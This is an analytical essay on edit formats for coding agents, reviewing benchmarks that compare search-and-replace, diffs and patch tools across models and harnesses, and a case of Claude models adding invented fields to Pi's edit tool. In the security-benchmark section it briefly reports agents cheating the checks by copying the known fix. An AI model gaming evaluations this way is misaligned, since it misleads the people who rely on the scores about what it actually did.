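Other explanations are less plausible for the results of *Diff-XYZ*, the benchmark from the software company JetBrains in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote search-and-replace blocks more accurately than unified diffs. Glukhov and colleagues took 200 edits in each of five programming languages from a total of 891 open-source projects, and gave every model the same instructions for each format. Claude 4 Sonnet got 94% of the edits right with search-and-replace and 82% with unified diffs. The figures were 88% and 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 68% and 23% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from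 Alibaba.

Search-and-replace was therefore better for the larger models from all four developers. If training on string replacement were the cause, Claude should have gained the most, but its 12-point gain was smaller than those of the other three developers' larger models. This suggests that the advantage comes from the format's design rather than from training, although Claude was already good at unified diffs and had less room to improve.

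The researchers also tested how well models read edits, by giving them the old file and an edit and having them write out the new file. GPT-4o got 94% right when the edit was in search-and-replace form and 86% when it was a unified diff. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 92% and 84%. Practice in writing a format seems less likely to matter for reading it, so search-and-replace may simply be easier to follow. Results were more mixed when models had to work backwards from the new file to the old one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85% with search-and-replace and 34% with unified diffs, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did slightly better with unified diffs.

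The benchmark didn't test how well models write V4A patches when asked to, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1 does better with V4A, the format it was trained on. Since GPT-4.1 scored 95% with search-and-replace, V4A could have beaten it by at most 5 points. The researchers also warn against treating the scores as predictions of performance in real products.

Early tests by the makers of Aider had the opposite result. A GPT-4 model did better with unified diffs than with search-and-replace, and Bölük recounts that the change raised its score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with unified diffs because it couldn't reliably produce valid ones. The tests measured a different problem, "lazy" models that left out code they should have written, and the models tested are long out of date. Still, the best format can depend on the model and on what the test measures.

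Another argument for string replacement is its popularity. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, finds exact string replacement in five of them. The study infers that developers independently found it more reliable than unified diffs or line numbers. Its popularity is weaker evidence now that developers train models on string replacement, because a builder may choose it for the model's familiarity with it. Some builders choose a format for each model instead of looking for a single best one. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven harnesses, Aider does this, and the open-source agent OpenCode gives OpenAI's GPT models a patch tool in place of string replacement. Cursor also matches formats to models.

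### Giving every format the same training

The cleanest way to separate design from training is to start with one model and train a copy of it on each format, using the same examples. Cheng and colleagues did this for the experiment in which unified diffs scored so badly, and they also tested formats that locate a change by quoting the surrounding code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average scores on five sets of Python tasks were:

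| Edit format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Unified diff, located by line numbers | 33.2% |
| Diff with just enough quoted context to be unique | 45.7% |
| Diff with at least three lines of quoted context | 54.4% |
| Rewrite of the smallest code block around the change | 56.0% |
| Rewrite of the function around the change | 57.3% |
| Rewrite of the whole file | 57.1% |

Each of these copies had the same amount of practice with its own format, so differences in post-training can't explain the 24-point spread; some formats are harder to learn than others.

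The researchers designed the block and function formats around the structure of the code. To prepare a training example, a program parses the file into a syntax tree, a nested outline of its functions, loops and other parts. It then finds the smallest part that contains the changed lines. In the function format, loops and branches don't count as separate parts, so changing one line inside a function means rewriting the whole function. If the text of the selected part occurs more than once in the file, the program adds neighbouring parts until the text is unique. In `client.py`, the model would replace all three lines of `save` to change the one number. The harness applies the edit as an ordinary text replacement, so it doesn't need the syntax tree.

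Rewriting a function takes more tokens than changing a single line but can take fewer than rewriting the whole file. On 80 tasks with longer code, the model solved 40.8% with the function format, using an average of 547 output tokens, and 39.8% with whole-file rewriting, using 648. When the researchers trained it to use whichever of the two was shorter, it solved 40.7% with 482 tokens. With the diff format that includes three lines of context, it solved only 33.8% and used 613 tokens, slightly fewer than whole-file rewriting.

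Cheng and colleagues think that models find complete blocks easier to write because they learned from well-formed code, while a diff often consists of disconnected fragments. If so, familiarity still matters, but it comes from pretraining on general text rather than from one developer's tools. A format that resembles ordinary code should then suit most models without tying them to a particular harness.

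An edit format can also combine syntax trees with hashes. A Hacker News reader built tools for the text editor Emacs that list the parts of a program with a hash for each, so that a model can replace a part by citing its hash. The reader said this "worked like a charm" but gave no measurements.

### Handing the edit to a second model

In *SWE-Edit*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), working largely at Microsoft, avoid choosing an edit format for the main model. The main model describes each change in plain English, and a smaller model, the editor, turns the description into an edit. Another small model, the viewer, reads files and passes on only the relevant parts. The main model never has to write an exact replacement, and its context stays shorter.

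The researchers tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5 mini in the two smaller roles. They compared it with GPT-5 using Anthropic's string replacement tool:

| Setup | Tasks solved | Edits without format errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| String replacement tool | 69.9% | 93.4% | $243.70 |
| With the viewer only | 70.3% | 94.3% | $225.00 |
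| With the editor only | 71.3% | 96.1% | $268.30 |
| With both | 72.0% | 96.9% | $200.10 |

The editor made edits more reliable but raised the cost, because GPT-5 read more code before describing a change. The cost fell only when the viewer made that extra reading cheaper. The baseline format was designed for Claude and may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, since Sweep found that GPT-5 performs best with `apply_patch`. A comparison with `apply_patch` would show whether plain-English instructions also beat the format that suits GPT-5 best.

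Three other models, Kimi K2, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, had more trouble with the string replacement tool. On the first 100 tasks, 76% to 82% of their edits were free of format errors. With the viewer and editor, the range was 94% to 96%, but GPT-5 mini wrote all of those edits, so part of the improvement could come from using a model that is better at writing them. The share of tasks solved rose much less, by 1.6 to 4.1 points, so most of the failed edits were evidently not what kept these models from solving a task.

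Zhang and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to be the editor. They used reinforcement learning on 2,800 edits from open-source projects and rewarded the model when its result matched the real change, ignoring whitespace and comments. One version could use only search-and-replace, while the other could also choose to rewrite the whole file. In the full system, the untrained model made 68.6% of its edits without errors when it could choose the format, and training raised this by 12.5 points to 81.1%. The trained version limited to search-and-replace reached 80.2%, so the choice of format added less than 1 point, although it cut the main model's cost from $244.70 to $215.90. GPT-5 mini reached 96.9% in the same role without this training.

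## The case that capable models adapt to whatever tools they are given

If a model is strong enough, the choice of format may hardly affect how well an agent works. The arguments for trained formats and for better-designed formats both depend on that effect being noticeable. A strong enough model can read an unfamiliar schema in the prompt, follow it and correct the occasional rejected call. It should then solve about as many tasks in another harness, though it might need more calls and tokens.

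Several studies from 2026 ran the same model in more than one harness, and most found small or inconsistent differences in the number of tasks solved. This is evidence of adaptation only if the harnesses also used different edit formats, and often they didn't. A native harness is one made by the model's own developer, such as Codex for GPT models or Claude Code for Claude models. It usually offers the edit format the model was trained on, but it also has its own system prompt, time limits and way of shortening long conversations. Moving a model to another company's harness can change all of these without changing the edit format, if the new harness offers the same one.

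### The same 80 tasks in two harnesses

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common assumption that a model solves more tasks in its native harness. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software kit and GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex kit. Both models also ran in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with models from many companies. Each model attempted the same 80 tasks twice in each of its two harnesses. Sixty-one tasks came from one organisation's private code repositories, and 19 were programming contest problems published after the models' training data ended.

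Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in its native harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in its native harness and 54.4% in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points. The 95% intervals for the difference (native minus deepagents) ran from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus 4.8 and from −4.4 to +6.9 points for GPT-5.5.

If leaving the native harness hurts a model, the difference should be positive. The intervals make an average penalty much above 7 points unlikely for either model on these tasks, but they don't rule out a penalty of 5 points, which many developers would care about, or a small benefit from leaving. Halving the width of the intervals would take roughly four times as many tasks. The 80 tasks are also an unusual mix, because Arjmandi included every task on which the two native pairings had disagreed in an earlier round. Such tasks make up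 30% of the 80 but 9% of the full set of 256.

The average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. In its native harness, the model did 9.0 points worse on repository tasks and 23.7 points better on contest tasks:

$$\frac{61}{80}\times(-9.0)+\frac{19}{80}\times 23.7\approx -1.2$$

When Arjmandi randomly shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels among the tasks, a contrast this large came up only about 3 times in 1,000. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and with so few contest tasks, the true advantage on them could be from 3 to 45 points. GPT-5.5 solved every contest task in both harnesses and scored 1.6 points higher on repository tasks in its native one, so it did not show the same pattern.

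Edit formats probably don't explain the split. Practice with a format should help most on repository tasks, where the agent has to change existing files, and least on contest problems, which usually require one new program, but the results for Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern.

Both models needed more tool calls to get the same results in deepagents. The median per run rose from 44.5 to 90.5 for Opus 4.8 and from 51.5 to 75 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 reached the 20-minute time limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one run in its native harness. In 11 of those 32 runs, it had already written a correct solution, so they counted as solved. Based on recorded usage at list prices, each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in deepagents for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much for GPT-5.5.

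The true cost ratio for Opus 4.8 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record and the ratio depends on which harness incurred the unrecorded spending. The ratio for GPT-5.5 is more certain, since nearly every run left a record and Arjmandi's estimate for the OpenAI account came within 4% of the amount billed.

Format lock-in could explain the equal scores and extra calls if the extra calls were retries after failed edits, but they could equally be smaller steps or more testing. Arjmandi didn't count failed calls separately and doesn't list the edit tools in any of the harnesses. So the study is very weak evidence about edit formats, though it is good evidence about native harnesses.

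### Comparing a new harness with a second run

Agents often get different results when they repeat the same task, so a difference between two harnesses in a single comparison can be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026) accounted for this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a shell. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical repeat changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%.

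The results for mini-SWE-agent are the most relevant to edit formats, because it has no edit tool and the model has to change files with shell commands. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model Liu and Han ran in all three harnesses, lost little, if anything, by working this way. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the easier tasks, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. Claude Code's lead on the easier tasks was probably between 0 and 4 points, and it wasn't statistically significant once Liu and Han allowed for the number of comparisons. On the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

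Weaker models differed more between harnesses, but probably for reasons unrelated to edit formats. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the easier tasks. In 34 runs, its last response hit a length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt it to continue. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3 to 4 times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks. It cost more partly because Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode.

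The research institute imec found a similar cost gap with the same model in *Does your harness matter more than your model?*. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33 of 64 tasks in Codex and 32 in Claude Code, but the computing cost was about $23 in Codex and $45 in Claude Code. Researchers who reported only total cost could easily attribute such gaps to unfamiliar tools.

### Taking the edit tools away

Liu and Han also removed the edit tools from Claude Code and left the rest of the harness unchanged. With the full set of tools, Claude Opus 5 solved 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs. Without the edit tools, it solved 36 and 37 in two runs. It also took slightly fewer steps, and its average cost per task was $1.42 to $1.63, compared with $1.51 to $1.83 with the full set. These runs show no sign of the extra retries or tokens that proponents of trained formats would expect.

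With only 45 tasks, however, the experiment would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time. Anthropic also trains Claude on a shell tool, so the experiment removed one familiar tool but left another. Opus 5 can evidently manage without its trained editor, but the experiment did not test how it would do with an editor in an unfamiliar format.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, made a similar comparison with weaker models. They built their own harness and tested four models in 176 settings, most of which varied how the harness shortened long conversations. Eight comparisons, one for each model on each of two benchmarks, tested a shell alone against a full set of tools that included a shell, a string replacement tool and tools for reading and searching files. The second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 command-line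 tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set | Shell only | Terminal-Bench, full set | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Results from the three Nemotron models fit the view that stronger models adapt. The largest solved more tasks with the shell alone, and its costs fell by about half on SWE-bench Verified and 30% on Terminal-Bench. It packed several operations into one command and made larger edits, so it needed fewer calls. The smallest kept calling tools that were no longer available, and on Terminal-Bench 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls. Fan and colleagues attribute this to patterns the model learned in training, and it seems the model was too weak to overcome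 them.

Mistral Medium 3.5 is harder to reconcile with this argument, because its results suggest that a strong model can still depend on particular tools for particular work. With the full set of tools, it solved more of SWE-bench Verified than any other model in the study, but its score fell 23 points when it had only the shell. About a third of its shell-only runs ended without any change to a file, compared with 1.2% of runs with the full set. On Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell, it scored higher without the other tools, though the difference could have been due to chance.

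These results also reflect differences between the settings other than the choice of tool. The full set of tools came with different instructions, and the harness checked Python code for errors after each edit made with its own tools. Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once. They don't report which edit formats the four models trained on, so it's unclear whether the string replacement tool was more familiar to them than the shell.

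### Higher scores in Cursor

The largest gaps between harnesses come from the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by Endor Labs, which sells security software to developers. Its 200 tasks come from 108 open-source Python projects. Each task involves code that was once part of a security fix, and separate tests check whether the agent's code works and whether it is secure. *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 87.2% of the tasks in Cursor and 61.5% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.1% in Cursor and 87.2% in Claude Code.

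Endor Labs later rescored the results after finding errors in its security scoring and cheating that its checks had missed, such as copying the known fix. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*, gives the corrected scores for five Claude models. Together with those for GPT-5.5, the shares of tasks with working code are:

| Model | Native harness | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 84.9% |
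| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 63.1% |

Five of the six models did better in Cursor than in their makers' own harnesses, which is evidence that a native harness isn't always the best one. The scores can't show how well a model works with an unfamiliar edit format, because Cursor gives each family of models the format it was trained on, so each model probably used a familiar format in both harnesses.

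Endor Labs' explanations have little to do with formats. Plate examined 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex and at least one other pairing solved. GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, which suggests a weakness in that harness. The faults in those 16 were ordinary programming mistakes, such as a new security feature that the agent never properly connected to the web framework. Sonnet 5 did worse in Cursor than in Claude Code mainly because it ran out of time. This happened on 65 of 200 tasks at the first attempt in Cursor and on 20 in Claude Code. Compagna found that Sonnet 5 needed a median of 46 turns per task in Cursor and 32 in Claude Code, but couldn't say why.

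*Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) describes a rejected edit in a native harness, Claude Code. The task required the agent to block access to files outside a certain folder. Fable 5's first draft applied the check everywhere it was needed, but the edit tool rejected the draft because the model hadn't yet read the file. When the model rewrote the code, it left out one of the checks, so the code still worked but was no longer secure. A single example proves little, but it shows how a rejected call can damage the final result even when the agent recovers and finishes the task.

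### How often the edit format changed

The edit tools available in the main comparisons were:

| Comparison | First setup | Second setup |
|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi: native harness and deepagents | Not listed | Not listed |
| Endor Labs: GPT-5.5 in Codex and Cursor | Patch | Patch |
| Endor Labs: Claude in Claude Code and Cursor | String replacement | String replacement |
| Liu and Han: Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and OpenCode | String replacement | String replacement |
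| Liu and Han: Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent | String replacement | Shell only |
| Fan and colleagues: full tool set and shell only | String replacement | Shell only |

None of these is known to have replaced a trained edit format with an unfamiliar one. A GPT model in Claude Code comes closer, because Claude Code offers its string replacement tool to every model, whoever made it. (The model can still avoid that tool by editing through the shell.)

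*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on 36 long tasks in AI research and development, running each model in its native harness, in OpenCode and in Claude Code, which uses string replacement for edits. OpenCode normally gives GPT models a patch tool and models other than OpenAI's string replacement. GPT-5.5 did slightly better outside Claude Code, with an average score 0.019 higher in Codex and 0.014 higher in OpenCode. Kimi K2.7 gained more, 0.046, by moving from Claude Code to OpenCode, even though both normally give it string replacement. Something about Claude Code other than string replacement seems to have held both models back.

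Other studies found no consistent advantage for native harnesses. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), a set of professional patent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in Claude Code than in Codex. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), where models try to improve another agent's harness, native harnesses won 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and 6 of 20 with mini-SWE-agent.

An exception is GPT-5.6 Luna, which passed 32.5% of the 77 everyday digital tasks in *EverydayBench* (2026) when run in Codex, 22.1% in the open-source harness Goose and 13.0% in Alibaba's harness, Qwen Code. The newer GPT-6 Sol had a smaller gap, passing 39.0% in Codex and 32.5% in Qwen Code, even though the Codex run used a higher reasoning setting. We would expect this if stronger models adapt better. But many of the tasks involve looking up or comparing information, so edit formats are unlikely to explain much of either gap.

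*AppSci-Bench* (2026) also found that models building AI agents did better on average in Claude Code and Codex than in the paper's own harness. It suggests that native harnesses may fit how their models use tools, but Claude Code used 1.5 to 3 times as many tokens, which could explain its advantage.

Most of these comparisons measure whether tasks get finished, so they can miss a lot of wasted work. Each extra call makes the model process the whole conversation again, so costs can rise faster than the number of calls. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) reports that in the same harness, Opus 5 made 75 tool calls per task and Fable 5.1 made 42, but Opus 5 reread four times as much stored text. A strong model that makes format errors but always recovers from them would get the same score as one that makes none. The share of tasks solved may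 therefore not reflect errors like those Opus 4.8 made in Pi, a minimal open-source harness.

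## The case that training on one set of tools makes models worse with others

A new model could solve more tasks than its predecessor and still make more mistakes with another harness's tools if its extra training all happened in one harness. In July 2026, Ronacher reported what looks like an example. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept making a small error when they called Pi's edit tool, and older Claude models did not.

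### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), Zechner explains that he wrote Pi partly because other harnesses handled tool calls badly with self-hosted models. He gave Pi a single interface to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Its edit tool therefore has to work with models trained on different formats.

The tool uses string replacement, but a single call can make several replacements in a file. The call contains a list named `edits`, and each entry has an old text and a new text. For the time limit in `client.py`, a valid call would be:

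```json
{
  "path": "client.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "def save(path, data):\n    timeout = 30",
      "newText": "def save(path, data):\n    timeout = 60"
    }
  ]
}
```

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field that Pi's schema doesn't contain:

```json
{
  "path": "client.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "def save(path, data):\n    timeout = 30",
      "newText": "def save(path, data):\n    timeout = 60",
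      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

Pi rejected such calls and asked the model to try again. The name of the extra field varied between failures. Some names, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` and `forceMatchCount`, would make sense as options in an editing tool, but others, such as `cost`, `notes` and `children`, have nothing to do with editing. In some calls, the model added `oldText2` and `newText2` and left both empty.

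In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, Opus 4.8 had chosen the right passage and written the right replacement, and both texts were correct down to the byte. Only the form of the call was wrong. In most of the failed replacements at Sweep, by contrast, the old text wasn't in the file.

An error like this mostly wastes time and tokens. If a call fails with probability $p$, and retries fail just as often, each successful edit takes $1/(1-p)$ calls on average. At a failure rate of 20%, 100 edits would take about 125 calls. If the error message always led to a valid second attempt, the same edits would take about 120.

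### When the calls failed

A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the error in Ronacher's tests. It appeared only in longer sessions, where the model had read files and diagnosed a problem before writing an edit of several lines. Many of those sessions didn't trigger it either, and Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. When Opus 4.8 continued Baudis's session, it failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier thinking blocks (its written reasoning) from the history halved the rate. Constrained decoding, through Anthropic's strict mode, eliminated the error in Ronacher's runs.

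He doesn't give the number of runs. Even a short series can separate a model with this problem from one without it, since a model with a true failure rate of 20% would get through 20 runs without an error only about 1% of the time. But telling a 20% rate from a 10% rate reliably takes about 200 runs in each setting, so the effect of the thinking blocks is less certain.

It's also unclear why the thinking blocks would matter. Removing them shortens the history, which might help by itself, and makes it look less like a typical training transcript, which might weaken whatever habit the model learned in training. The session may also have already contained malformed calls. If so, part of the 20% could come from the model repeating them.

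### How a forgiving harness could cause the error

Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or a very similar harness. Older Claude models were also trained on tools, but Anthropic didn't yet have a widely used harness of its own to train them for. Claude Code's source is closed, so he read the compressed version of the program that users receive to see how it handles edits.

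Claude Code's edit tool has a flat schema, with no list of edits inside the call:

```json
{
  "file_path": "client.py",
  "old_string": "def save(path, data):\n    timeout = 30",
  "new_string": "def save(path, data):\n    timeout = 60",
  "replace_all": false
}
```

The last field is optional and controls whether the tool changes every match. Anthropic doesn't document this schema. Its documented text editor tool uses different argument names, so a harness built from the documentation won't match Claude Code's format.

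Claude Code also repairs many malformed calls before running them. It drops unknown fields, accepts `old_str` for `old_string` and `path` for `file_path`, converts values of the wrong type, and fixes broken codes for special characters. If part of a tool call leaks into the text meant for the user, Claude Code has the model try again. Ronacher presumes that the `old_str` alias dates from when Claude trained on the documented editor. If so, Claude may have carried names from one trained format into another tool before, and Anthropic dealt with it by accepting both names.

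The next step in the argument concerns rewards. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training changes the model's parameters in proportion to

$$A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the transcript, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives it, and $A$ is how much better the transcript scored than the average attempt. When $A$ is positive, training makes every token the model wrote more likely, including the tokens of a useless extra field. A harness that ignores the extra field gives the call the same score as one without it, so training does not systematically remove the field.

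A strict harness might not do much better. If it rejects the call and the model succeeds on the next attempt, the transcript can still get the full reward. Rejecting the call discourages the error only if the extra step lowers the score, for instance because training penalises long transcripts or the model runs out of time.

The lack of a penalty also explains only why the habit would survive, not how it began. Ronacher suggests that it began with `replace_all`, from which Opus 4.8 may have learned that an optional field can follow the new text. Pi's tool has no such field, and the model has not learned a name for one there. It may therefore make up a plausible name each time, which would explain why the names vary so much.

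The invented names fit this only partly. `unique`, `requireUnique` and `forceMatchCount` all concern the number of matches, as `replace_all` does, but `cost` and `notes` don't. His examples also don't include `replace_all` itself, which is presumably the name the model has practised most.

He observed the invented fields in the model's calls and the repairs in Claude Code's program. The rest is his inference about training that Anthropic has not disclosed. Even if Anthropic trained these models in Claude Code, it could have removed the repairs for training and kept them in the product, where they help users.

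Claude Code silently drops unknown fields, so Opus 4.8 could be inventing them there as often as it does in Pi without anyone noticing. The model would then look worse in Pi only because Pi's checks are stricter. That would still fit the idea that training in a forgiving harness leads to malformed calls, but it wouldn't be format lock-in, because the model would make these errors just as often in the format it was trained on. Comparing the raw calls in both harnesses would settle this, but Ronacher doesn't report such a comparison.

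### Is the nested list the real problem?

Pi's format may simply be harder to write. Ronacher believes, based on markers that have leaked into Claude's output, that Claude writes a simple text argument without escaping it but writes a list such as `edits` as JSON. A long edit can therefore require several hundred tokens of text full of backslashes, after which the model has to close the string and choose between a closing brace and a comma.

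A comma at that point makes an error unavoidable, because JSON requires another field name after it and the model has already used both fields in the schema. A single wrong token is therefore enough to produce an invented field. This would explain why the extra fields come last, why the text before them is correct and why some of the names are meaningless. If Ronacher is right about how Claude writes its arguments, Claude Code's flat tool avoids the problem because the new text isn't inside JSON.

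He treats this as part of his own explanation, since a habit learned in training could make a model more likely to choose the comma. The structure could also cause errors without any special training, but then it's unclear why older models avoided them. Perhaps newer models write longer edits or combine more of them in a single call, but his post has no data on edit length or the number of edits per call.

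Pi's history shows that the `edits` field has caused other problems. According to the *Changelog* in pi-mono, Pi's code repository, the nested list became the tool's only format in March 2026. Before that, a call could give `oldText` and `newText` directly, much as in Claude Code. Morph's *pi-mono*, a mirror of the repository, lists a change from April 2026 that made the tool accept a list sent as one quoted string. A later version of Pi began to accept a single edit without a list around it. Models had evidently got this field wrong in several ways, at least one of them before Opus 4.8. None of these entries mentions invented fields, so that error could still be new.

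A bug in Pi may also have contributed. In JSON Schema, the standard that tool schemas follow, extra fields are allowed unless the schema forbids them. Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the notes from the company behind Pi, lists a November 2026 fix for Anthropic tool schemas sent without strict mode, which were "not telling the model that extra arguments are forbidden". If the bug already existed in July and covered the entries inside `edits`, Opus 4.8 hadn't been told that extra fields were forbidden there. The notes don't specify when the bug began or whether it covered nested fields. If all the Claude models received the same schema, the bug also can't explain why newer ones did worse than older ones.

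Invented fields also occur outside Pi. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* includes the use of parameters that aren't in the schema in its list of the most common tool-use errors. It gives the likely cause as "model over-generation without strict mode", which describes the symptom more than it explains it, and recommends turning strict mode on. The entry was already there in June 2026, so it isn't a response to Ronacher's post. Anthropic doesn't name any models there or say whether the error has become more common.

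### Older Claude models and Codex models

The comparison with older Claude models is the best evidence that something about newer training is responsible. If every model received the same tool and history, neither the nested list nor a faulty schema can fully explain the difference between them. Ronacher says none of the older models showed the error, but he doesn't say which ones he tested, how often he ran them or whether they all continued the same session.

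If Ronacher switched models in the middle of a session, the older models saw a different version of the session from the one Opus 4.8 saw. According to Pi's *Changelog*, until October 2026 the new model received the old one's reasoning as ordinary text after such a switch. Opus 4.8 still failed about 10% of the time with the reasoning removed altogether, so this difference probably isn't the whole explanation.

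He had been more optimistic a few months earlier. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, he found that it adapted exceptionally well to other edit tools, and he expected models to keep getting better at following any schema that came with good instructions. But Opus 4.5 came out before March 2026, while Pi's edit tool still accepted the flatter format. If his early impression came from Pi, the change in Pi's tool could explain part of the apparent decline. This would affect his account of how models have changed over time, but not his later tests if the older models used the nested list too.

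Ronacher also tested all the Codex models available to him, which excluded GPT-5.6, and none of them had this problem. OpenAI trains its Codex models in its own harness too, so heavy training in one harness isn't enough to cause it. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- OpenAI's harness may be less forgiving. Codex's constrained decoding may have given its models little chance to earn rewards with malformed patches. This would support the hypothesis about forgiving harnesses.
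- A V4A patch looks nothing like Pi's edit tool, whereas Claude Code's edit tool is very similar to it. A close resemblance may trigger a habit that doesn't quite fit, the same risk that lies behind OpenAI's advice on custom search results.
- OpenAI's software may have prevented the error. In the harmony format, the model marks the start of a JSON passage, and the software can use that marker to turn on constrained decoding. A check for valid JSON alone would let extra fields through, but a check against the full schema would not. He doesn't report which checks applied in his tests.

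The result also doesn't show that Codex models work equally well with every format, since they reportedly did worse with hashline in Bölük's benchmark. OpenAI's models have had other trouble with arguments in Pi. The November release that fixed the Anthropic schemas also fixed a problem with GPT, Grok and Microsoft models used through GitHub Copilot. According to Releasebot, these models filled in optional arguments they should have left out with empty strings or invented values. Those arguments were in the schemas, so this error was different from the one in Opus 4.8's calls.

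### Pi's fixes and the newest models

Pi first dealt with the problem by changing the schema to allow "model-invented extra replacement fields". Ronacher thinks the same kind of leniency helped cause the error. He had warned that other harnesses would have to inherit the quirks of whichever harness dominates training.

Pi later offered strict mode for its main tools as an experiment, and version 0.86.0 turned it on by default where the provider supports it. Anthropic rejects requests whose strict tools are too numerous or too complex, so Pi then resends the tools without strict mode, according to Releasebot. These limits fit Ronacher's guess about why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode. He had been sceptical of constrained decoding because it can reduce the quality of a model's output, but this case made him much more favourable to it.

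Willison asks whether harnesses like Pi should instead offer several edit tools and choose the best one for each model, as Cursor does. For Claude, that could mean copying Claude Code's schema. Since Anthropic doesn't document the schema, builders would have to extract it from Claude Code and recheck it after each update.

It's unclear whether newer models still make the error. Pi's release notes list support for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and several GPT-6 models, but don't report any tests for invented fields. Ronacher left Claude Fable out of his tests in July because he suspected that Anthropic's safety classifiers might pass some requests to Opus without his knowledge.

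Pi's users are now unlikely to notice the error even if it persists, because strict mode blocks invented fields, and the looser schema Pi uses when it has to turn strict mode off may accept them. A proper test of Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 would need to disable strict mode, continue long sessions like the one from Baudis, and count the extra fields before Pi or Claude Code removes them.

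## Do agents learn what a tool does or what it is called?

In Ronacher's tests, Opus 4.8 chose the right text to replace but still wrote an invalid call, so a model can understand a task without calling the tool correctly. Researchers have studied this problem more systematically with interface perturbations, which change a tool's name or schema but not the task or what the tool does. When a tool is renamed, a model that has learned what it does should use the new name in the prompt, while a model that has learned only the name will keep writing the old one.

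### Why the training score can't tell

Suppose two agents shop on a test website with two actions, `search` and `click`. To select an item, one agent finds the matching action in the prompt's descriptions and writes the name given there. The other ignores the descriptions and always writes `click`. As long as the action is named `click`, the agents write identical calls and both pick the right product in 80% of tasks, so no reward or imitation loss computed on this interface can favour one over the other. If the website's owner renames the action to `press`, the first agent still scores 80% and the second scores 0%.

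Real models are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a model takes the name from the prompt 90% of the time and otherwise writes the old one, that each task needs seven calls, and that one invalid call ends the task. Its score after the renaming would be

$$0.8 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.38.$$

A habit that affects one call in ten would then halve the score. But if the model always recovered after an error message, the score would stay at 80%. The size of a drop therefore depends on how long the task is and how well the model recovers, as well as on how much it has memorised.

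*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models in the Codex harness, with and without disturbances to the agent's interactions. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on one benchmark without the disturbances, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much with them.

A drop in score also doesn't reveal its cause. After `click` becomes `press`, an agent could fail in at least three ways:

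- It doesn't understand what `press` does, so it searches again or gives up.
- It understands `press` but writes the call wrongly, for instance by leaving out the item.
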